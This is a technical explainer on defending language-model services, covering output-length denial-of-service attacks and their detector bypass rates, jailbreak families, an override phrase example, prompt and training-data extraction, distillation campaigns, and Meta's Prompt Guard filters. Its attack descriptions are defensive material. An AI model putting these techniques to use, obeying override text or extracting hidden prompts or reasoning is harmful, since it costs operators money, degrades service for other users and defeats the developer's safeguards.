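Predicting the length of the answer is more promising, and it takes little extra compute for anyone who runs their own model. The model has to process the prompt during prefill anyway, so the operator could add a small predictor like the one Liu and colleagues used to train ReasoningBomb. That predictor was about 71% accurate at comparing two new puzzles by expected answer length, and equally accurate on a model it hadn't been trained on. This is too low for blocking requests, but it may be good enough for deciding where to run them. Gu and colleagues describe a system that estimates how many tokens each request needs and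 sends it to a group of machines configured for that length, so the operator doesn't have to prepare every machine for the longest possible request.

ReasoningBomb's training rewarded puzzles that were predicted to produce long outputs, so an operator might well be able to flag them with a similar predictor. Liu and colleagues didn't include one in their detector tests. An attacker who expected such a predictor could instead search for prompts whose output length it underestimates.

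### Monitoring the answer as it grows

A monitor can count the tokens generated so far without predicting anything. The shop's assistant normally answers in 400 tokens, so an alarm at 2,000 would catch any attack that lengthens a single answer, after wasting at most 2,000 tokens. A mathematics tutoring service couldn't use that threshold, because Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, generated an average of 12,662 tokens on benign AIME competition problems.

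A monitor can also look for repetition, which should catch a model that LoopLLM has trapped in a loop. This check could miss a puzzle that makes the model generate thousands of tokens of varied reasoning, and it could flag useful output that is normally repetitive, such as tables and code.

Repetition across requests is a separate signal. Without a reward for variety, Liu and colleagues' puzzle-writing model produced nearly the same puzzle every time, with an average similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical). An operator could easily detect an account that keeps sending the same puzzle. The reward reduced average similarity to 0.54, which makes it much harder to match one request to another.

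Zhang and colleagues also had a model examine the output for signs of an attack. It flagged every GCG-DoS and P-DoS output, but only 0% to 50% of the AutoDoS outputs, depending on the target model. Most of the rates they report are multiples of ten, so the samples were probably small.

Live monitoring requires access to the output as the model produces it. A company that uses a vendor's reasoning model may see neither the reasoning text nor a running count of its tokens, so it has to rely on a limit the vendor enforces.

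### ReasoningBomb's results against detectors

Liu and colleagues tested three detection set-ups with Qwen3-32B as the target:

- The input detector combined a perplexity filter with a judge, the general-purpose model GPT-4o, which assessed whether the user seemed to be deliberately causing excessive reasoning. It flagged a prompt if either method did.
- The output detector gave GPT-4o the first 2,000 tokens of the target's output. Waiting for the whole answer would have defeated the purpose.
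- The joint detector flagged a request if the input or the output detector did.

| Prompts | Average output tokens | Flagged by input detector | Flagged by output detector | Flagged by joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (benign) | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (benign) | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
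| OverThink | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 512 tokens | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

ReasoningBomb bypassed the input detector 99.8% of the time, the output detector 98.7% and the joint detector 98.4%. The joint detector flagged 1.6% of the attacks and 1.1% of the competition problems, so it barely distinguished between them. It blocked Engorgio and AutoDoS completely, but both made this model produce less output than a benign mathematics problem did.

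AutoDoS prompts had very low perplexity in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the GPT-4o judge probably caught them here. A perplexity filter alone might have missed all of them.

The detectors that Liu and colleagues tested did badly, but the results cover only one target model and one version of the attack. The judge was a general-purpose model released in 2024, and it had to infer the user's intent, which a well-written puzzle doesn't reveal. Nobody tested a classifier trained on such puzzles, or one that also had the account's history. Gu and colleagues likewise treat the bypass rates as a reason to doubt these detectors, but not every future one.

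The attack's training didn't use the detectors' results either. A better detector might therefore catch the same puzzles, although an attacker could then add that detector to the training. The kettle shop also has an easier option that a general-purpose assistant lacks. Its assistant discusses only kitchen goods, so a filter that rejects off-topic messages could block a logic puzzle without estimating how much computation it would take.

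### Hard limits and requests to be brief

Gu and colleagues prefer limits to detection because a limit doesn't have to classify anything. An attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until a detector misses it, but no prompt can produce a 5,000-token answer if the server enforces a limit of 4,096. The limit also restricts legitimate users who need more than it allows.

Many methods for shortening reasoning don't enforce a maximum length. Concise CoT instructs the model to reason briefly, which shortened responses by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. The model can still exceed the requested length, and a hostile user can tell it to ignore the instruction. CoT-Valve instead adjusts the model's weights, and reduced the average reasoning length on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. It still sets no maximum for a prompt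 designed to make the model continue.

Conformal Thinking stops the reasoning when a statistical test indicates that more of it is unlikely to help. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the requests, which an attacker can violate. These methods can all save money on ordinary traffic, but only a limit enforced while the model is running guarantees a maximum cost.

### Where the limit applies

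A hard limit may not reduce the work if it is in the wrong place. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it.

One example of an emission cap comes from image recognition. An object detector proposes many boxes that might contain objects, then compares them to remove duplicates, and some attacks flood this comparison with false boxes. Under four such attacks, lowering the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10 reduced the output from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But the software applied the limit after the comparison, so the result doesn't show that the comparison took any less work.

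TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects from one video frame to the next, uses an admission cap to limit how many objects enter the matching stage. The cap alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds.

The shop could make the same mistake with reviews. Suppose its assistant has a model summarise every review of a kettle and then uses the five most relevant summaries. Limiting the answer to five summaries doesn't help if an attacker has posted 500 reviews, because the model still summarises them all. The shop needs to limit how many reviews it sends to the model.

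A limit on the length of the answer also limits the number of decoding steps. It doesn't limit prefill, which needs a separate cap on input length.

### Accounting, scheduling and timeouts

An attacker can get around a limit on each answer by sending many requests, so the operator also needs to count each user's tokens over time. One common method is a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. With a maximum of B tokens and a refill of r tokens a minute, a user can consume at most B + rt tokens in t minutes.

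Suppose the shop sets B at 20,000 and r at 1,000. An ordinary customer could get 50 answers of 400 tokens at once, and then two or three a minute. The attacker who earlier caused 230.4 million output tokens in a day would get at most 1.46 million. At $10 per million tokens, the cost would fall from $2,304 to $14.60.

A token allowance works only if the service deducts tokens before they are used. If it waits until each answer ends, an attacker can start a hundred requests at once while the allowance still looks full. The service should therefore reserve the most tokens a request could use and return the unused ones afterwards.

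Fair scheduling decides whose request runs next. Suppose an attacker submits 20 requests that take a minute each, just before a customer asks a two-second question. If the server handles one request at a time in order of arrival, the customer waits 20 minutes. If it alternates between users, a method called round robin, the customer waits about a minute. But the attacker's turns are 30 times as long as the customer's, so if these were the only two users, the attacker would get about 97% of the machine's time. A scheduler that counts tokens instead of turns could divide the time more evenly.

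Timeouts limit how long a request can take, but if they include time spent in the queue, an attacker can fill the queue with requests and a customer's short question may expire before the model starts on it. The server also has to stop generating when the timeout expires, or it will keep producing tokens for an answer that nobody receives.

An operator can limit how many tool calls an agent makes in a task. This limit would have shortened the courier attack described earlier, in which each call stayed within its own output limit.

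### How PD3F combines scheduling and early stopping

Zhang and colleagues' PD3F combines several of these ideas. Its first stage schedules requests according to each user's past behaviour. When a request finishes, the system records the time it took, the peak memory and processor use, and the lengths of the input and output. It then calculates two measures. The consumption index compares the request with the average benign one:

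I_c = ‖(T, G, L_out)‖ / ‖(T̄, Ḡ, L̄_out)‖

Here T is the running time, G the peak processor use, L_out the output length, and the bars mark the benign averages. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares. As written, the formula combines seconds, percentages and tokens without rescaling them, so output length probably dominates the result. The second measure, the tendency index, compares the request's pattern of time, memory, input length and output length with the benign pattern.

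Each user has a reputation score. A request that is normal on both measures raises the score, and one that exceeds both thresholds lowers it sharply. Users with higher scores go first, and users who have waited a long time gradually regain lost points.

The second stage shortens answers for users with low scores. The length at which PD3F begins to intervene is

L_u = L_min + (S_u / S_initial) × (L_max − L_min),

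where S_u is the user's current score, S_initial the score of a new user, L_max the system's output limit and L_min twice the average benign output. At the shop, L_min would be 800. With an output limit of 4,096, a new user could get 4,096 tokens, a user with half the initial score 2,448, and a user with a score of zero 800. Beyond that length, PD3F increases the probability of the end-of-sequence token, especially if the model is repeating itself. The answer then usually ends soon afterwards instead of stopping abruptly, but the operator has to control the decoding to do this.

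PD3F can't evaluate a request until the request has finished, so an attacker's first request gets through. An attacker can also reset their score by opening a new account. If the attack comes from a planted document, as with OverThink, PD3F would lower the score of the innocent customer whose question retrieved the document.

Zhang and colleagues claim that PD3F improves access capacity by up to 500% over first-come, first-served scheduling. They measured access capacity as the rate at which ordinary users' requests finished during an AutoDoS attack. The improvement was about 200% over round robin, which already prevents one user from blocking the queue. The main test had ten ordinary users and apparently two attackers, who each sent five requests to a server that handled one request at a time. The researchers chose the one-at-a-time setting to maximise the defence's effect. The gain would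 probably be smaller on a commercial server that processes many requests together.

Both of PD3F's stages, scheduling and early stopping, contributed to the defense. When AutoDoS attacked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing PD3F's scheduling with round robin reduced ordinary users' throughput from 0.26 to 0.09 requests a minute. Removing early stopping increased the time to process the whole set of requests from 18,758 to 67,943 seconds.

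Zhang and colleagues conclude that PD3F preserves normal performance when there is no attack. This seems broadly true for five of the six models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model handled only 0.38 requests a minute with PD3F, compared with 0.63 under first-come, first-served scheduling.

PD3F also had a reported precision of about 99% in identifying attacks. But the benign requests in the test were mostly short questions, and the two categories expected to contain longer legitimate requests were empty. The test therefore does not measure how often PD3F would penalise someone who needs a long report, the user it is most likely to harm.

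### What limits cost legitimate users

A lower output limit reduces the damage from an attack but also cuts off difficult legitimate work. Liu and colleagues repeated their server simulation with four limits. The table gives the results when 10% of requests were ReasoningBomb prompts.

| Output limit | Attackers' share of computing time | Fall in ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
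| 8K tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16K tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32K tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

Even the lowest limit left the attackers with much more than their share of requests. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on AIME problems, so a 16K limit would cut off many correct solutions. Users who get no answer may also send the question again, which adds to the load.

Gu and colleagues prefer limits that adjust to each request's difficulty. That should help honest users, but a puzzle designed to look difficult could also get a higher limit. The shop may find it simpler to set a low limit and let customers ask for a longer answer.

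Per-user limits depend on how a service identifies users, since a large office may share one account and an attacker can open fifty. Gu and colleagues describe a test of this problem with Bounded Escalation, a defence for cloud services that analyse images from users' devices. The defence gave each source its own allowance and reserved some capacity for authenticated customers. Attackers with many identities could still overload the service together, so the defence could also apply one limit to all unauthenticated users combined.

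Adding the overall limit reduced the 99th-percentile latency for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests that the service rejected rose from 2.8% to 52.1%. Users whose requests were rejected got a result from the less accurate model on their own device. In a service without such a fallback, the limit would leave about half of legitimate unauthenticated requests unanswered.

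### A task that stays within every limit

Separate limits on each step don't limit the total. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where an order is, and a hostile tool makes every step as long as possible. The shop has set these limits:

- A model call may produce 4,000 tokens, and a filter's check of that call 2,000.
- An agent may make 10 calls.
- The main agent may start three helpers, each with its own 10 calls.
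- If the task fails, the system may restart it twice.

Each call produces 3,900 tokens and each check 1,900, so no step reaches its limit.

| | Ordinary task | Task under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per attempt | 3 | 40 |
| Tokens per call | 200 | 3,900 |
| Tokens per filter check | 100 | 1,900 |
| Attempts | 1 | 3 |
| Total output tokens | 900 | 696,000 |
| Cost at $10 per million | $0.009 | $6.96 |

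The task uses 773 times as many output tokens as usual without violating any rule. It lasts two and a half hours if each call takes 50 seconds, each check takes 25, and the steps run one after another. If each agent reprocesses its own earlier output at every call, that adds 2.1 million input tokens.

Gu and colleagues measured the same problem with TrackShield. In one version of the tracking software, the limit on the matching stage held, but an earlier stage it didn't cover took about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. They also found that none of the defences they reviewed had been shown to limit an attack across a whole system.

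The shop could give each task a single budget of, say, 20,000 output tokens. Every call, check, helper and restart would draw on it, and the system would reserve tokens before each step. Under the same attack, three rounds of a call and a check would use 17,400 tokens. The remaining 2,600 are too few for another full round, so the agent should stop and use some of them to tell the customer that it couldn't find the order. The attack would still use about 22 times as many tokens as an ordinary task, down from 773 times.

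All the components must share this budget. If the courier runs one of the helpers on its own servers, the shop can't count that helper's tokens unless the courier reports them, and can't stop the helper unless the courier accepts a limit. The shop would also need a larger budget for a customer who legitimately asks the agent to check 50 orders at once.

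## Harmful requests, jailbreaks and extraction prompts

A budget limits the resources a task can use, but it doesn't stop a short harmful answer. A fake receipt might take 150 tokens, fewer than the shop's usual answer. A filter needs evidence from the text or the sender's behaviour to stop it, and the kind of evidence depends on the class of malicious prompt.

### The topic and the help sought

Recognizing a harmful request takes both its topic and the kind of help the person wants. One customer might ask the shop's assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix with descaler, while another asks how to fill a room with the fumes. Both messages involve the same chemicals, but only the second is a request for help causing harm.

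A filter therefore needs a content policy that sets out what help the service gives and withholds. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) describes how Anthropic turned such a policy into a filter. The company started from a list of the types of questions its models should refuse, and had its model Claude write many acceptable and unacceptable exchanges. It counted questions about mustard as acceptable, but not questions about mustard gas. Anthropic then translated the examples into several languages, rewrote them in ways jailbreakers often use, and trained the filter on the result. Without the acceptable examples, the filter might learn to treat the word "mustard" itself as dangerous. Anthropic was mainly concerned with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so its examples would do little to help the kettle shop detect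 requests for fake receipts.

Cybersecurity is harder because the same answer can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose someone pastes the code of a login page into a general-purpose assistant and asks whether an outsider could get in without a password. The answer could help the page's developer repair a flaw or an intruder exploit it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls such fields dual-use.

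A filter can partly judge a request about a software flaw by the exact help it seeks. Explaining the flaw and how to fix it mostly helps the developer. A working program that exploits the flaw could help a defender or an intruder, since professional testers also have to prove that a flaw is real. Help with running that program against a named company's website and deleting the traces mostly serves an intruder. Permission would change the verdict in some of these cases, but a filter can't verify a claim of permission. The service would have to check who the customer is separately and give the filter the result.

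Severity matters too. Let p be the probability that the person means harm, H the harm from helping someone who does, and C the cost of refusing someone who doesn't. Refusing is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If helping an attacker is 9 times as bad as refusing an honest user, the service should refuse when p, the probability that the user is an attacker, is above 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A service could therefore reasonably answer a question about a hobby website and refuse an equally suspicious one about a power station. H, the harm of helping an attacker, should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is small if the information is already in a public manual. Nobody can estimate H precisely for a power station, but even a rough estimate can change the decision for the same filter score.

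Some requests have a harmful purpose but an ordinary topic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One network approached American men in the medical professions by replying to their social media posts about golf. A request for a friendly reply to a post about golf wouldn't violate any sensible content policy. Hassan and colleagues consider plain harmful requests usually easy to detect, but they define these as requests that openly state the hostile purpose, which a scammer can leave out.

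### Attempts to displace the rules

An attempt to override the model's rules is the evidence of a jailbreak, whatever the person then asks for. For example, a customer who wants a kettle shop's AI assistant to write a football poem can use the same role play as someone who wants weapon instructions.

Hassan and colleagues define jailbreaks more narrowly, as prompts that conceal a harmful objective, which leaves out the football poem. A filter trained only on jailbreaks with harmful goals may learn to recognise the goals and miss the same technique in a prompt with a harmless goal.

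Most jailbreaks belong to a few broad families.

| Family | What a filter can look for | Innocent text that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | A new identity for the model that exempts it from its rules | A novelist wants dialogue for a villain |
| Override | A claim that earlier instructions no longer apply | A customer says to ignore their last message because they meant the red kettle |
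| Disguise | Encoded text, odd spelling or letters replaced by digits | A customer types badly or mixes two languages |
| Gradual escalation | A series of turns that moves towards prohibited help | A student asks harder questions as they learn |

The first three can leave evidence in a single prompt, but each turn of a gradual escalation can look harmless, so the evidence is in the direction of the conversation.

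Anthropic's filter did well against jailbreaks aimed at its prohibited topics. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 86% of 10,000 model-written jailbreak prompts worked on Claude without the filter and 4.4% with it. In a separate test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got more than five, and Anthropic offered the prize only for all ten. This reasonably tested for a universal jailbreak, which removes all of a model's defences at once, but partial success could be enough for an attacker who needs only one of the answers. The results date from early 2025 and don't cover jailbreaks with harmless goals.

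A jailbreak with a harmless goal may not need blocking. An unwanted football poem does the shop very little harm, so the shop can let the main model handle the request. A general-purpose service might still record the attempt, because some people test a technique on something innocent before using it for something worse. Curious users do this too, so a single attempt is weak evidence of bad intent.

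### Leaked instructions

The model receives the developer's hidden instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, and it can copy from any part of that sequence. A customer may therefore get the instructions by asking the assistant to repeat, summarise or translate the text before their message.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2024), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested simple requests of this kind on 11 models and found that they often revealed the hidden prompt. An attacker also has to check that the model didn't invent plausible instructions. The researchers did this by comparing the answers to several different requests, since invented versions are less likely to agree.

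An input filter can look for questions about the model's instructions, but a customer's question about what the assistant is allowed to help with can look similar. Checking the output is often more useful because the shop knows what text it wants to protect. It can search each answer for phrases from its instructions and withhold any answer that contains a long match. An attacker can avoid an exact match by asking for the instructions in another language or in code, so the shop should keep discount codes and supplier prices out of the instructions.

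### Memorised training data

A model trained to predict text can store some passages of its training data word for word, particularly those that occur many times. An attacker tries to make the model reproduce these passages and then has to separate the genuine ones from invented ones.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extracted memorised training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a very large number of texts with the model and ranked them by signs of memorisation. One sign was low perplexity in a passage that an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. The compression test excludes passages that are predictable only because they repeat themselves. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates and found that 604 were memorised, including some that contained people's names and contact details.

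Chat models are less likely to continue arbitrary text because their later training teaches them to answer questions instead. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got around this in ChatGPT by giving it an endlessly repetitive task. After a while, it sometimes stopped the task and produced memorised text. They collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with about $200 of queries.

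An input filter would have had little to detect in the GPT-2 study, where the prompts were either empty or short pieces of ordinary web text. The repetitive task is easier to recognise, and a monitor for long or repetitive output might also catch it. A model's developer can compare its answers with the training data. The kettle shop rents its model and doesn't have that data, so it can only look for text that resembles personal details, such as telephone numbers.

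### Copying a model through ordinary questions

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a large "teacher" model can pass its abilities to a smaller "student" with very little loss of performance. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and the objection is to doing it without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. A single question can't be systematic, so this definition requires evidence from more than one prompt.

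Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports three campaigns, attributing over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. All three targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Google has reported a smaller campaign, which sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder.

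Anthropic also gives an approximate example of the prompts, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and offer insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. The kettle shop could send the same prompt with its own sales figures. The campaign became visible only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

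In some cases the prompts come from people with no part in the campaign. According to a later Anthropic report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. A filter that judged these requests harmless would usually have been correct.

The number of requests per account may not be suspicious either. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives figures for a campaign against OpenAI in July 2026. The last column shows the average number of requests per account.

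| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns against Anthropic, reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Peak of the campaign against OpenAI, over two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

An average of two requests a day would not trigger any practical per-user limit. Some accounts could be very busy, but the average shows how few requests each one has to send. Resellers can spread requests this thinly because they run large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network that had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

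### Requests for hidden reasoning

Some distillation prompts do contain evidence, because they ask for the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Reasoning is valuable training material because it shows the student model how the teacher model reached a result, and many providers hide it. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. OpenAI sends the hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next message so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. In the July campaign, the operators copied these blocks into new conversations and asked the model to write out the contents. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that allowed this.

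A filter can recognise many such requests one at a time. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, describes how OpenAI uses classifiers to check incoming requests and the model's output, including data that the model passes to tools. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with automated attackers, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model and the safeguards changed together, so these figures don't show how much the classifiers contributed.

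Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the company's safeguards cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure measures reasoning tokens, so the number of ordinary answers collected may have fallen much less. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the safeguards, which include a two-stage classifier, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

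Anthropic generally doesn't charge for a request refused before any output, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since September 24, 2026 the company has billed some blocked requests even when the model produced no answer. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for an attacker. It also makes false positives more serious, because a legitimate developer can be charged for a request the filter blocked by mistake. Clubic adds that the evidence for the safeguards comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques.

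Protecting the reasoning may also achieve less than these figures suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other received only what an ordinary user can see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO reports that the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the second copy did better with less. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That may be right at high levels of computation, but the experiment suggests that a student can still learn a great deal from visible answers. Each of those answers may be harmless or even help someone defend a system, so there may be no grounds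 for a filter to block any of them individually.

The companies' claims about who ran these campaigns deserve more caution than their descriptions of the traffic. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence linking the core of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot, which had denied that month that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The accusers compete with the companies they name, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the accusers have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission. The US government has sided with them. ASIS International quotes a White House memo alleging that the campaigns used jailbreaks as well as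 tens of thousands of proxy accounts, so one campaign can include prompts from both classes.

### From a phrase to an account's history

The classes in this section differ in how much text or behaviour a filter needs before it can reach a reliable verdict.

| Unit of evidence | What it can reveal | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase | Some jailbreaks and attempts to get hidden instructions | A claim that the developer's rules no longer apply | Someone quotes the phrase to ask what it means |
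| A whole prompt | Plain harmful requests | A company's login code, with a request for a program that breaks in | The company's own security team is testing the page |
| A conversation | Gradual jailbreaks | Questions that approach prohibited help one step at a time | A student is learning the subject |
| An account's history | Distillation, mass extraction of training data and some scams | Thousands of similar tasks aimed at one skill | A company has automated one kind of work |

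A filter that receives one prompt can't judge the last two. Improving its accuracy wouldn't solve this, because the evidence isn't in its input.

An operator can give the filter the whole conversation, but the filter then has to reread it at every turn. Over 20 turns of 300 tokens, it processes 63,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 if it checks each turn alone. Small filters also have trouble with conversations. The F1 score of Hassan and colleagues' ensemble fell from 0.757 on single prompts to 0.660 on conversations. They hadn't trained it on conversations, and the two tests used different data, so part of the drop may have causes other than length.

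An account's history helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a distillation campaign, and that a certain kind of prompt is twice as common from those accounts as from ordinary ones. If the prompts are independent, each one doubles the odds:

odds after n prompts = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ

| Prompts of this kind | Probability that the account belongs to a campaign |
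|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 99% |

Real prompts are not independent. A company that has automated one task sends the same kind of prompt all day, so the twentieth prompt adds almost nothing to the probability, and the true figure after 20 prompts would be well below 99%. The second row also shows why the attackers spread their work across so many accounts. With four requests per account, as in OpenAI's July figures, no account would look suspicious on its own.

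The service then has to link accounts before it can combine evidence from them. Anthropic found that the DeepSeek accounts used identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. None of these signals is in the text of a prompt. OpenAI also has a second level of defence that combines signals from requests and accounts. Once it has confirmed a violation, it acts against the whole network. According to OKDIARIO, this affects thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

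Mistakenly banning an account is more serious than mistakenly blocking a single prompt, because the customer loses the whole service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who review suspicious activity and, where the evidence allows, identify who is responsible. That takes longer than a filter's check, although Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. Because resellers mix their traffic, a ban can also cut off people who only wanted ordinary access to the model.

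The kettle shop has only part of this evidence. It can keep each customer's conversations and notice when one customer keeps testing the assistant's rules. The model's vendor receives all the customers' messages through the shop's single account and can't easily tell the customers apart unless the shop adds an identifier to each request. But only the vendor can compare the shop's traffic with that of thousands of other businesses, so it is much better placed to find a campaign that sends four questions through each business.

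## What filters mean by "malicious"

Suppose a customer tells the kettle shop's assistant to ignore its instructions and write a poem about football. This message is malicious under Meta's definition for its filter Prompt Guard 2, because it tries to override the developer's rules. It is safe under Meta's definition for another filter, Llama Guard, because a football poem harms nobody. A polite request for a fake receipt is unsafe under Llama Guard's definition but not malicious under Prompt Guard 2's.

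Developers of filters define the prompts they want to catch in four main ways:

- By intent: what the writer is trying to do, such as override earlier instructions.
- By content: the subject of the prompt and the help it asks for.
- By effect: what the text might cause a model to do.
- By policy: whatever rules the operator has written, which can differ from one service to the next.

Many filters combine these, and their developers use "malicious", "unsafe" and "attack" for different sets of prompts. A recall of 95% for one filter and 90% for another may therefore measure detection of different kinds of prompts.

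### Prompt Guard's original three labels

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in 2024 with three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. The jailbreak label covered explicit attempts to override the developer's instructions or the model's training. The injection label covered commands that seem out of place, or instructions aimed at a language model. Meta's example of an injection is an instruction on a website for the model to recommend one product over all others.

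Meta separated the labels so that developers could filter users and third parties differently. It suggested checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, because people phrase requests in many ways and developers usually want to block only clear violations. For third-party text, such as web pages and tool results, Meta recommended the stricter check for both labels. Such text shouldn't normally contain anything that looks like a prompt, and a planted instruction can hurt a user who has done nothing wrong.

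The filter gives each text three probabilities that add up to 1, and Meta's sample code turns them into two scores:

user score = p(jailbreak)

third-party score = p(injection) + p(jailbreak)

Suppose a text gets 0.15 for benign, 0.80 for injection and 0.05 for jailbreak. As a customer's message it scores 0.05 and passes. As a product review it scores 0.85, and the shop would probably drop it. The filter does the same calculation in both cases, but the shop uses a different result depending on how the text arrived.

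Meta published scores for a few short examples. A request for a poem had a user score of about 0.00001, while the opening of an attempt to override earlier instructions scored 0.9999. A tool result reporting a successful login had a third-party score of 0.02, while one that instead contained an instruction to send the user to an outside website to reset their password scored 0.97.

The injection label was very broad. Meta's code describes the third-party score as the probability that a text contains any embedded instructions, "malicious or benign". The shop's help page might include a note for staff, such as "Tell customers to register the kettle before they make a claim." The assistant should probably follow this, but the note fits the label's definition about as well as the password message does. The label is even less useful for customers' messages, since most of them are instructions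 to a language model.

On one set of difficult documents, Prompt Guard 1 caught 71.4% of the planted instructions with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The benign documents were similar texts with no embedded instructions, so the test didn't measure how often the filter would flag a harmless note like the one on the help page.

### From three labels to two

Prompt Guard 2 followed in 2025 with only two labels, benign and malicious. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation for the larger of its two versions, a prompt is malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether it could cause harm or is likely to work. Because the only relevant intent is to override instructions, a plain request for help making a weapon is benign under this definition.

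Meta dropped the injection label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". The staff note on the help page suggests why, although Meta doesn't report how often the label caused problems.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide for developers, calls the change a simplification and recommends the new filter as a drop-in replacement for every use of the old one. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the narrower definition. Neither the planted product recommendation nor the instruction about resetting a password tells the model to disregard anything. Both were injections under the old labels but appear to be benign under the new definition, even though the password message could lead a user to a thief. A shop that used the old filter mainly on reviews should test the new one on such texts before switching.

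Meta's *PromptGuard 2* describes the filter as a detector of universal jailbreak attempts, which can arrive in a user's message or a tool's output. This description fits the definition better.

With a single score, the shop can still set a lower threshold for reviews than for customers' messages. A lower threshold catches texts that look somewhat less like an override, but unlike adding the injection probability, it doesn't extend the filter to a different kind of text.

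### What the higher recall measures

Meta compared the old and new filters on a private collection of jailbreaks and benign prompts, built from datasets it hadn't used in training. It also tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents using tools encounter instructions planted to divert them.

| Filter | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate (English) | AUC (English) | AUC (several languages) | Attacks prevented in AgentDojo |
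|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.998 | 0.995 | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 78.4% |

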